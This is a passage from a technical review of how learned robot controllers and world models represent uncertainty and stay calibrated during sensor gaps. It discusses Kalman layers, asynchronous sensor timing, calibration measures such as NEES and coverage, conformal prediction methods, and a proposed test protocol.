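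Luis also designed a task in which uncertainty should matter. The agent receives noisy numbers and has to decide whether their true average is above or below zero. It is rewarded for a correct decision and penalized for a wrong one. It can request another number at any time, but each request usually reduces its reward slightly. The agent with the Kalman layer requested more numbers than agents with other kinds of memory and got more reward. When the noise was within the training range, it did as well as an agent given the exact mean and standard deviation. With more noise, it did worse than that agent but still better than the others.

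In one episode, the first two numbers were misleadingly large and positive. An agent with a similar layer but no filter update made the wrong decision after four numbers, while the agent with the full Kalman layer kept requesting numbers and decided correctly. Luis picked this example by hand, but it fits the broader results.

Even in this task, the policy received only the layer's mean. That mean is a list of internal numbers, not an estimate of one physical quantity, and training can make some of them represent how much evidence the agent has collected. A policy can therefore account for uncertainty without receiving an explicit variance. But uncertainty encoded this way is hard for anyone else to read, so a supervisor or a safety monitor could not use it to stop the machine.

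The learned Kalman model VRKN did better than the RSSM under noise and missing images, which may be evidence for explicit uncertainty, but the models differ in too many ways to be sure. Delay-Aware Dreamer, which uses an RSSM to predict through missing observations, allows a cleaner comparison. Its belief can consist of one sampled state or several. Karamzade and colleagues gave the policy all the samples side by side and found that more samples generally helped slightly.

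Karamzade and colleagues suggest that one sample is enough because the RSSM also has a deterministic memory, which preserves information along the whole sequence. Their reconstructed images partly support this. The images were blurrier after long delays than after short ones, as one would expect if the model was averaging over several possible positions, so a single sample may still carry some information about uncertainty.

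The choice of tasks may also explain this result. They run in the MuJoCo simulator, where only the starting state is random. If the agent had a good state estimate before the gap and has a record of its own actions, only one current state is possible, so extra samples add little. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about robots whose surroundings can change during a gap.

In a separate test, Karamzade and colleagues added noise to the actions in the HalfCheetah task to make it random, and tested delays of 0 to 10 steps. The table compares average returns with those of Encoding, a rival method.

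| Noise variance | Encoding | Delay-Aware Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,189 | 4,985 |
| 0.2 | 3,539 | 3,400 |
| 0.4 | 2,598 | 2,348 |
| 0.6 | 1,769 | 1,708 |
| 0.8 | 855 | 1,093 |
| 1.0 | 384 | 588 |

The Delay-Aware Dreamer paper credits the method's lead at high noise to its explicit belief. That may be right, but the method was slightly behind at moderate noise, and most of the experiments used a single sample. A more useful test would vary the number of samples in the noisy version of the task.

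### When sensors run at different rates

Even a healthy robot has some old readings, because its sensors run at different speeds. Its software can usually calculate how old each reading is and when the next one is due. Anand, Anand and Vishe (2026), in *World Models Under Asynchronous Sensor Observations*, tested whether these two numbers help a world model predict. They trained three versions of a small transformer:

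- *A-ZOH* receives the latest reading from each sensor, held until the next one arrives.
- *F-blind* also receives each reading's staleness.
- *F* receives the staleness and the time until the next reading.

The models learned to predict the sensor readings of three simulated walking robots. Some sensors updated at every step, others every five steps, and the slowest, which measured the body's velocity, every ten. The gaps between readings were either fixed or varied by up to 10% or 50%. Each model then predicted 50 steps ahead under two conditions. In one, sensing was cut off and the model's own predictions replaced the scheduled readings. In the other, real readings kept arriving on schedule. A score of 1 meant a perfect prediction of the slow sensors, and 0 meant a prediction no better than holding their last value from before the test.

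Knowing the time until the next reading made no measurable difference. It changed the average score by +0.031 ± 0.049 (95% interval) with sensing cut off and by −0.0005 ± 0.0066 with scheduled readings. Anand and colleagues had predicted this. If the schedule neither depends on nor affects the robot's state, knowing the schedule can't improve the best prediction of that state.

They then built a simple system in which the schedule does affect the state, because a new motor command takes effect only when the velocity sensor updates. They compared two runs with the same starting state and commands, but with the next update at step 37 in one and step 44 in the other. The true velocities differed by up to 9.14. The table shows how far apart each model's predictions were. The models in the first two columns trained on the most irregular schedule.

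| Model | Irregular, sensing cut off | Irregular, readings arrive | Regular, sensing cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-ZOH | 1.36 | 8.36 | 4.07 |
| F-blind (adds staleness) | 3.02 | 8.42 | 4.98 |
| F (adds time to next reading) | 7.31 | 7.67 | 6.05 |

With sensing cut off and an irregular schedule, the model given the time of the next update captured 80% of the true difference, compared with 33% for the model given only staleness. The advantage disappeared when real readings arrived, because they showed that the command had taken effect. It was also small and uncertain with a regular schedule, which a model can learn by counting steps. When an update only reported the state without releasing a command, the two runs were identical, and all three models correctly predicted almost no difference. The test could therefore detect a benefit where one existed, which makes the lack of benefit for the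 walking robots more convincing.

### Staleness as an input

Anand and colleagues conclude that staleness is useful, but their results for the walking robots are mixed. Subtracting A-ZOH's scores from F-blind's gives the effect of adding staleness:

| Robot | Variation in schedule | Sensing cut off | Readings arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | None | −0.024 | −0.005 |
| | 10% | −0.005 | +0.016 |
| | 50% | +0.039 | +0.022 |
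| HalfCheetah | None | +0.024 | −0.005 |
| | 10% | +0.030 | −0.001 |
| | 50% | +0.007 | −0.003 |
| Walker2d | None | −0.139 | −0.030 |
| | 10% | +0.022 | −0.005 |
| | 50% | −0.070 | −0.007 |

Staleness improved the score in only 7 of 18 cases. Anand and colleagues designed the study to measure the effect of the next reading's timing, so they give no intervals for this comparison. The two models also have inputs of different sizes, so some of the differences may come from the networks themselves.

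The effect may be weak because the model can already infer staleness from its input history. That history covers the last 32 steps, and a held value usually changes when a new reading arrives, so the number of steps since the last change usually shows how old the reading is. A controller with a shorter memory might benefit more from an explicit staleness input.

Staleness seems more useful when a planner uses the model to choose actions. Using it raised the average return in five of six comparisons, including from 254.5 to 373.5 for the Ant robot on the most irregular schedule. But the planner worked well only for Ant, and there are no intervals for these differences either. Adding the time of the next reading reduced that Ant return to 300.5.

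All these prediction scores measure how close a single predicted value came to the truth. None of the models reported an uncertainty, and Anand and colleagues note that the timing of the next reading may still matter for calibration. In the Kalman filter example, two predictions of the pole's lean could be identical, but the standard deviation is 0.15 if the last reading is one step old and 0.58 if it is ten steps old. The age of a reading can therefore be essential for estimating uncertainty even if it doesn't improve the prediction.

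The time until the next reading could affect the decision to slow down in the same way. With the earlier limit of 0.3 on the standard deviation, the controller can carry on if the next reading is due in three steps, but should begin stopping immediately if it is due in ten. A schedule can provide this time only while the sensor works. When a camera fails, the schedule still lists a reading that won't arrive, and a controller that relies on it may wait too long to stop.

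## Does calibration hold during a sensing gap?

A controller that uses its uncertainty estimates to decide when to stop needs those estimates to stay accurate after the readings end. No published study seems to have tested this for a learned controller acting through a gap. The closest evidence comes from traffic and air-quality sensors, where prediction intervals that looked accurate overall were too narrow after long outages. Conformal prediction, the standard statistical method for correcting intervals, doesn't solve the problem by itself because it relies on an assumption that a sensing gap usually violates.

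### Measuring calibration

The simplest measure of calibration is *interval coverage*, the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the reported interval. A 90% interval should have 90% coverage. But a useless model could also achieve this by reporting the full range of possible values in 90% of cases and an empty interval in the rest. Good forecasts must also be *sharp*, meaning their intervals are as narrow as the evidence allows.

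A *proper scoring rule* measures both properties at once. It assigns each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known, and reporting the true probability gives the lowest average penalty. One example is the Brier score, $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a cup tips over in 80% of pushes. A forecast of 80% has an average penalty of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for a forecast of 100% and 0.25 for one of 50%.

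*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) evaluates intervals with the interval score, which is the width of the interval plus $2/\alpha$ times the distance by which it missed, where $\alpha$ is the permitted share of misses. For a 90% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so missing by one centimetre adds as much to the score as 20 centimetres of extra width.

Engineers who build filters often use the *normalised estimation error squared* (NEES):

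$$\text{NEES} = (x-\hat x)^\top P^{-1}(x-\hat x).$$

Here $x$ is the true state, $\hat x$ the estimate and $P$ the filter's reported covariance. With one state variable, this is the squared error divided by the reported variance. The average should equal the number of state variables, and a higher average means the filter is overconfident. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) reports an average of 23.29 for a drone tracker with four state variables, so the tracker's reported covariance was about six times too small.

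Another common check is how often the NEES falls within its expected range. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026) reports this for position estimates on driving data, where the share should be 90%. It was 77% for a basic KalmanNet, 59% for a more elaborate version and 45% for a classical non-linear filter. The average NEES should have been 2. With the largest 5% of values left out, it was 0.84 for the elaborate KalmanNet, which overestimated its own error, and about 250 for the classical filter, which greatly underestimated its own.

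Learning the noise levels can improve calibration. In tests on a simulated dancing robot, *CoCo-InEKF* (2026) learned how much weight to give each contact with the ground. Its NEES was in the expected range more often than the NEES of filters that treat each contact as either on or off, although it wasn't trained to improve this measure.

NEES requires the true state, so engineers can compute it only in simulation or with an accurate external tracking system. Runtime monitors instead use the innovation test, which relies on sensor readings rather than the true state and so can't check calibration during a total gap.

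### Why coverage must be reported by gap length

Suppose a robot has fresh data at 95% of its time steps, and its 90% intervals contain the truth in 92% of those. The other 5% of steps fall in long gaps, where coverage is only 52%. The overall coverage is

$$0.95 \times 92\% + 0.05 \times 52\% = 87.4\% + 2.6\% = 90\%.$$

In long gaps, the intervals miss the true value almost half the time, even though overall coverage looks perfect. An engineer can find this problem only by calculating coverage separately for each gap length.

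Huang and Chang (2026), in *When Sensors Fail*, trained a recurrent neural network to forecast the next 12 readings, with 90% intervals, in networks of traffic and air-quality sensors. They then grouped the forecasts by how long the sensor had gone without a reading. They called an outage long if the sensor had missed more than 12 consecutive readings by the time of the forecast.

| Record | Overall coverage | Coverage in long outages |
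|---|---|---|
| METR-LA (traffic) | 89.3% | 86.4% |
| AQI-36 (air quality) | 91.8% | 57.5% |
| AQI-437 (air quality) | 91.9% | 79.3% |

The AQI-36 result is strikingly close to the invented example. The two air-quality records share some stations, though, so they are not independent evidence.

These figures also leave out most of the long outages. Huang and Chang needed the actual reading to check a forecast, but a sensor that has not reported for a long time often stays out. In the traffic record, only 7.6% of the forecasts made during long outages had a reading to check against. If nothing is assumed about the rest, the true coverage could be anywhere from 7% to 99%. Huang and Chang also ran 30 stricter statistical tests that allow for dependence between sensors and between time steps. Of these, 26 were inconclusive and four had no usable data.

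Robot researchers can avoid this problem by withholding readings from a working sensor, because they then still have the truth for every step.

### Recalibrating a learned dynamics model

Engineers can correct a model's probabilities after training it. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a simple way to do this for models that predict the next state:

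1. Split the recorded transitions into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train the model on the training set.
3. For each transition in the calibration set, find where the true next state fell in the predicted distribution.
4. Learn a function that converts the model's probabilities into the frequencies actually seen.

For example, if the true value falls below the model's 90th percentile only 70% of the time, the function relabels that point as the 70th percentile. The agent repeats the procedure as it collects more data.

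Malik and colleagues applied this recalibration to a probabilistic ensemble based on PETS. On the HalfCheetah task, the recalibrated agent came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 time steps, half as many as the previous leading method needed. They also tested a program that ordered perishable goods for a shop. Recalibration cut the total of wasted items and unmet demand from 20,506 to 16,793 units. It increased waste but greatly reduced shortages, because the original model had been too confident that its orders would meet demand.

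This is good evidence that calibration can improve decisions, but the procedure corrects one-step predictions. The falling-pole filter with the wrong growth factor shows why that may not be enough during a gap. One step after the last reading, its 90% intervals contain the true lean about 80% of the time. Making every interval 26% wider brings coverage up to 90%, but after ten steps the same correction raises coverage only from 4% to 6%.

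### Video models trained for calibration

In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) built calibration into the training of a video world model, which generates video from an initial image and a sequence of robot actions. A second network, the probe, uses the model's internal features to estimate the probability that each small part of the generated video is accurate to within a chosen threshold. They trained the probe with proper scoring rules such as the Brier score, which reward estimates that match the true probability.

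In the main tests, the model received the first image and the entire action sequence, then generated the rest of the video. This resembles a camera failure in which the controller still has a record of its commands. To measure calibration, Mei and colleagues grouped the predictions by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were accurate. On DROID, a large collection of robot-arm recordings, the average difference was 7 percentage points and the largest was 17. They also ran a real robot arm 50 times with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or gripper attachments. The average difference rose to 10 points, a good result for conditions outside the training data.

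The probe was less successful at finding which parts of a video were wrong. On Bridge, another set of robot recordings, the correlation between confidence and error (ideally −1) was −0.37 for a version with one fixed accuracy threshold and −0.17 for a version that accepts any threshold. Confidence can be right on average without being very informative about individual predictions.

Averages can be especially misleading here because most parts of the generated videos had small errors. A still background could make the calibration look good even if the probe was overconfident about the cup. Mei and colleagues also combined all the frames of each video in their calibration figures, so we can't tell from them whether calibration got worse with time since the last real image. In one example with unfamiliar lighting, the reported uncertainty rose as the generated video deteriorated. But Mei and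 colleagues warn that a model with a short history may lose track of uncertain regions over time.

Ordinary video models can't be relied on for calibrated predictions without such training. *CaliBench* (2026) tested six recent models on nine scenes with known odds, such as rolling dice, and generated 32 videos per scene with each model. Most combinations of model and scene were significantly miscalibrated, usually because the model kept producing the same few outcomes. In the dice scene, Veo 3.1 produced only one outcome. If a world model behaves like this, generating many possible futures during a gap won't show how uncertain the real future is.

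### Split conformal prediction

*Split conformal prediction* turns a model's past errors into an interval with guaranteed coverage, even if the model itself is poor. UNISafe set its disagreement threshold by a conformal method. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Train the model and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Run it on $n$ new cases and record a score for each, such as the distance between the predicted and true positions.
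3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score $q$.
4. For each new prediction, report every position within distance $q$ of it.

Suppose a robot arm has predicted the position of a cup in nine test runs, with errors of 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.4 cm. For 90% coverage, $k$ is $10 \times 0.9 = 9$, so $q$ is the ninth smallest error, 2.4 cm. The arm should allow for an error of up to 2.4 cm in its next prediction. With 99 runs, it would use the 90th smallest error, which is less sensitive to one unusual run. With only eight runs, $k$ would still be 9, but there is no ninth error, so no finite interval has the guarantee.

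*Safe-Ballbot* (2026) explains that this works because the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The cup example has ten errors including the new one, so the new one has a one in ten chance of being the largest. The result holds for any model and any distribution of errors.

The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration runs and the new run could be put in any order without changing their joint probability. Runs under the same conditions usually satisfy this. The guarantee applies to the average over many runs, so coverage can still be poor in a particular situation.

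Engineers often divide each error by the model's estimated standard deviation before sorting. The final interval is then $q$ times that standard deviation, so it widens as the estimate grows. Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein (2026), in *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions*, developed several such methods for Kalman filters, including versions for beliefs with more than one peak. But scaling helps only if the estimated uncertainty rises during the gap. If it stays flat, as ensemble disagreement did in Berger and colleagues' test, the corrected interval does not widen either.

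### How a gap breaks the guarantee

The most obvious problem is that errors depend on the length of the gap. Even with a perfect model of the falling pole, a fixed threshold calibrated one step after the last reading would be about 0.24, and ten steps into a gap the error would fall within it only about a third of the time. Dividing the error by the standard deviation would fix this for the perfect model, but not for the filter with the wrong growth factor.

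Sensors also fail more often in difficult conditions. A hand is most likely to cover the lens when someone is reaching into the scene, which is when the cup is most likely to move. Bright sunlight or dust may blind one camera and make the remaining sensors less accurate. An engineer who calibrates the system by switching off the camera at random moments in a quiet laboratory will probably see smaller errors than real failures produce.

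The controller's own mistakes during a gap can also take the robot into situations that never occurred in the calibration runs. The calibrated interval may itself change the controller's behaviour, for example if an engineer adds a rule that slows the robot when the interval gets wide. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a threshold calibrated under one policy is not directly valid for the next. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes how people and other machines can also change their behaviour in response to a more cautious controller, so that the original calibration data no longer represents what will happen.

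In principle, an engineer can correct for such changes by giving more weight to calibration runs that resemble the new conditions. This requires estimating how much more likely each run is under the new conditions than under the old ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such quantities are hard to calculate, especially for high-dimensional data, which includes camera images.

### Separate thresholds for different gaps

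A more practical repair is to use a separate threshold for each gap length or combination of missing sensors. In *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023) developed this idea for data tables with missing entries. They first proved that filling in the missing values and applying conformal prediction gives the right overall coverage, regardless of why they are missing. But coverage for a particular combination of missing values can still be far too low.

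In one set of simulations, coverage fell as more values were missing. The standard method's intervals hardly widened, even though the network was told which values were missing. Giving a model a missing-data flag therefore doesn't ensure wide enough intervals.

The method hides the same values in the calibration data that are missing from the new case. If a new case lacks its second and fifth values, the method removes those values from suitable calibration cases, makes new predictions for them and calculates the threshold from the resulting errors. The stricter of two versions uses only cases that then have exactly the same values missing. The other keeps every case, but its intervals can be unnecessarily wide. With ten values, there are 1,023 combinations in which at least one value is available, so waiting for enough natural examples of each would be impractical.

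Zaffran and colleagues also tried the method on records of 28,855 trauma patients, predicting their platelet levels. For the combinations of missing values they compared, it brought coverage closer to 90% than standard conformal prediction did.

The same approach suits sensing gaps. An engineer could take 100 complete recordings, hide the last 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 images from the model, and calculate a threshold for each gap length. Every recording would provide an error for every length, so this needs no more recordings than a single threshold. Separate thresholds for gaps in the wrist camera, the scene camera and both together would cover partial failures.

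The guarantee for each combination assumes that values go missing completely at random. A hand over the lens violates this assumption, even if the engineer matches the gap length carefully. Recordings also leave out the effect of the controller's own mistakes during a gap. To include that effect, the engineer has to run the controller again with the images withheld.

### Bounds that hold for a whole gap

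When each step in a sensing gap has its own 90% interval, the chance that all the intervals contain the true value is usually below 90%. If misses were independent, all forty intervals in a two-second gap would contain it only 1.5% of the time. Real errors tend to persist from one step to the next, so the chance is usually higher than that.

One solution, which *Safe-Ballbot* describes, is to divide the allowed chance of a miss among the steps. To keep the total chance below 10% over forty steps, the interval at each step may miss only 0.25% of the time. This requires at least 399 calibration runs and usually produces very wide intervals.

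Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Shield*, instead gave each run a single score, its largest scaled error:

$$R = \max_{h}\frac{|x_h-\hat x_h|}{\sigma_h}.$$

Here $h$ is the number of steps ahead and $\sigma_h$ is a typical error at that step, calculated from the training data. Conformal prediction turns these scores into one threshold $q$, and the interval at step $h$ extends $q\sigma_h$ on either side of the prediction. With 90% probability, all the intervals contain the true values. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses a similar score but chooses the scaling at each step to make the bound as tight as possible.

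Kim and colleagues used their intervals to check the plans of simulated vehicles parking by camera. With a tractor and trailer, the full method parked successfully in 82.3% of trials and never violated a safety constraint, while a version without the safety check succeeded in 60.4% and was unsafe in 34.4%. The guarantee covers a plan that the vehicle follows without replanning, much as it would have to if the camera failed just after planning. But the method replans from each new observation, so these results don't show how it would perform in a real sensing gap.

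Choosing between plans also weakens the guarantee. A planner examines many candidates and favours those that look safe and effective, which may include plans whose errors happen to be favourable. The 90% figure doesn't hold for all candidates at once, and it applies to the chosen plan only if that plan is exchangeable with the calibration runs. Kim and colleagues state this condition, but a planner that searches extensively could easily violate it.

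Another limitation is that $\sigma_h$ depends only on how far ahead the model is predicting, so the interval is just as wide for a stationary cup as for one that someone has just knocked.

*Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) bounds the error of the state estimate over a complete run. This method seems the best fit for a sensing gap because an engineer could calibrate it on runs in which the controller acts with its camera off, so the errors would include the effects of the controller's own actions. The method needs the true state only during calibration, and the controller must stay the same afterwards.

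If the controller changes, the engineer needs to calibrate again. *Who Moved My Distribution?* looks for a threshold that is still correct after everyone has adjusted to it. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* adds a margin to cover the difference between successive versions of the controller.

### Adaptive methods need the true outcome

*Adaptive conformal inference* drops the exchangeability assumption and adjusts the intervals as outcomes arrive. Its update is

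$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. A lower $\alpha_t$ makes the next interval wider. With a target of 10% misses and $\gamma = 0.01$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001. The changes balance when one interval in ten misses.

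El Halabi and Brandt studied what happens when each outcome arrives $\tau$ steps late. They proved a limit on how far the actual miss rate can be from its target after $T$ steps. If $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.1, the limit is

$$\frac{\tau}{T}\left(\frac{0.9}{\gamma}+1\right).$$

Over 10,000 steps with $\gamma = 0.01$, this worst-case limit is 0.9 percentage points for a delay of one step and 36 points for a delay of forty. Real results may be much better, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the delay grows.

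The limit also assumes that every outcome eventually arrives, but many outcomes in a sensing gap never do. When the camera returns, it shows where the cup is now, but not where it was during the previous forty steps. The method can't widen its intervals during the gap, because there are no observations to show that the cup is outside them. If it then scores its last predictions against the new image, it will probably find large errors and widen the intervals just after observations resume.

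This is even harder in state estimation. Weisman and colleagues point out that online conformal methods generally don't suit it, because the true state usually stays hidden even when the sensors work. A good camera can provide an approximate substitute for the true state, but only while it captures usable images.

Some methods can learn when outcomes are seen only occasionally. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) gives more weight to an outcome that was unlikely to be seen. If the chance of seeing it was one in twenty, the update counts it twenty times. This requires some chance of seeing the outcome at every step, and there is no such chance while the camera is dead.

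*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the system either makes a prediction or requests the correct answer at each step. It gets no feedback on the predictions it acts on, but it uses the requested answers to choose a suitable threshold. The required share of requests falls as the run gets longer, from 10% for 1,000 steps to 1% for a million. This approach might work for a robot that can stop and ask a person, but it doesn't help one that has to keep moving and has no other way to get correct answers.

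### Testing a controller with observations withheld

An engineer can test calibration during a gap directly, using a simulator or a laboratory with an external tracking system:

1. Choose several gap lengths, such as 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps, and include one longer than any gap in the training or calibration data.
2. Start some gaps at random and others at difficult moments, such as when the gripper touches the cup. Use frozen images as well as flagged missing ones.
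3. Let the controller act on its own estimate throughout the gap, while the simulator or tracking system records the true state. Repeat each run from the same starting point with the sensor working.
4. At every step, record the error, the reported uncertainty, whether the 90% interval contains the truth, and whether an alarm has sounded.
5. Plot the results against the time since the last real observation. Use different runs from those that set the intervals and alarm thresholds.

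The table shows the results this test would give for the falling-pole filter with the wrong growth factor. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

| Steps without readings | Typical error | Reported standard deviation | Coverage of 90% interval | Average NEES (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 90% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 26% | 7.9 |
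| 10 | 1.70 | 0.33 | 4% | 26 |
| 20 | 5.95 | 0.46 | 0.1% | 168 |

The reported uncertainty rises at every step, so a plot of it alone would look reassuring. Coverage reveals the problem after a single step.

The *alarm delay* is the time between the error passing a tolerable limit and the alarm sounding. If the limit is 0.3 for both the error and the reported standard deviation, the typical error passes it at the third step and the alarm sounds at the ninth. At 20 steps a second, the controller would act on an unacceptable estimate for about 0.3 seconds without warning. The results should include runs in which the alarm never sounds, because omitting them would make the average delay look shorter. They should also include the false-alarm rate with working sensors, because an alarm could avoid any delay by being always on.

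A useful baseline for any uncertainty estimate is a simple timer that sounds an alarm after a fixed number of steps without a new observation. To check whether the estimate adds information beyond elapsed time, an engineer can compare runs at the same point in a gap and see whether those with higher reported uncertainty also have larger errors.

The precision of a coverage measurement depends more on the number of runs than on the number of time steps. If coverage is close to 90%, 100 runs per gap length measure it to within about 6 percentage points, and 400 runs to within about 3. Forty steps from one run are not forty independent tests, because an estimate that is wrong at one step will probably still be wrong at the next.
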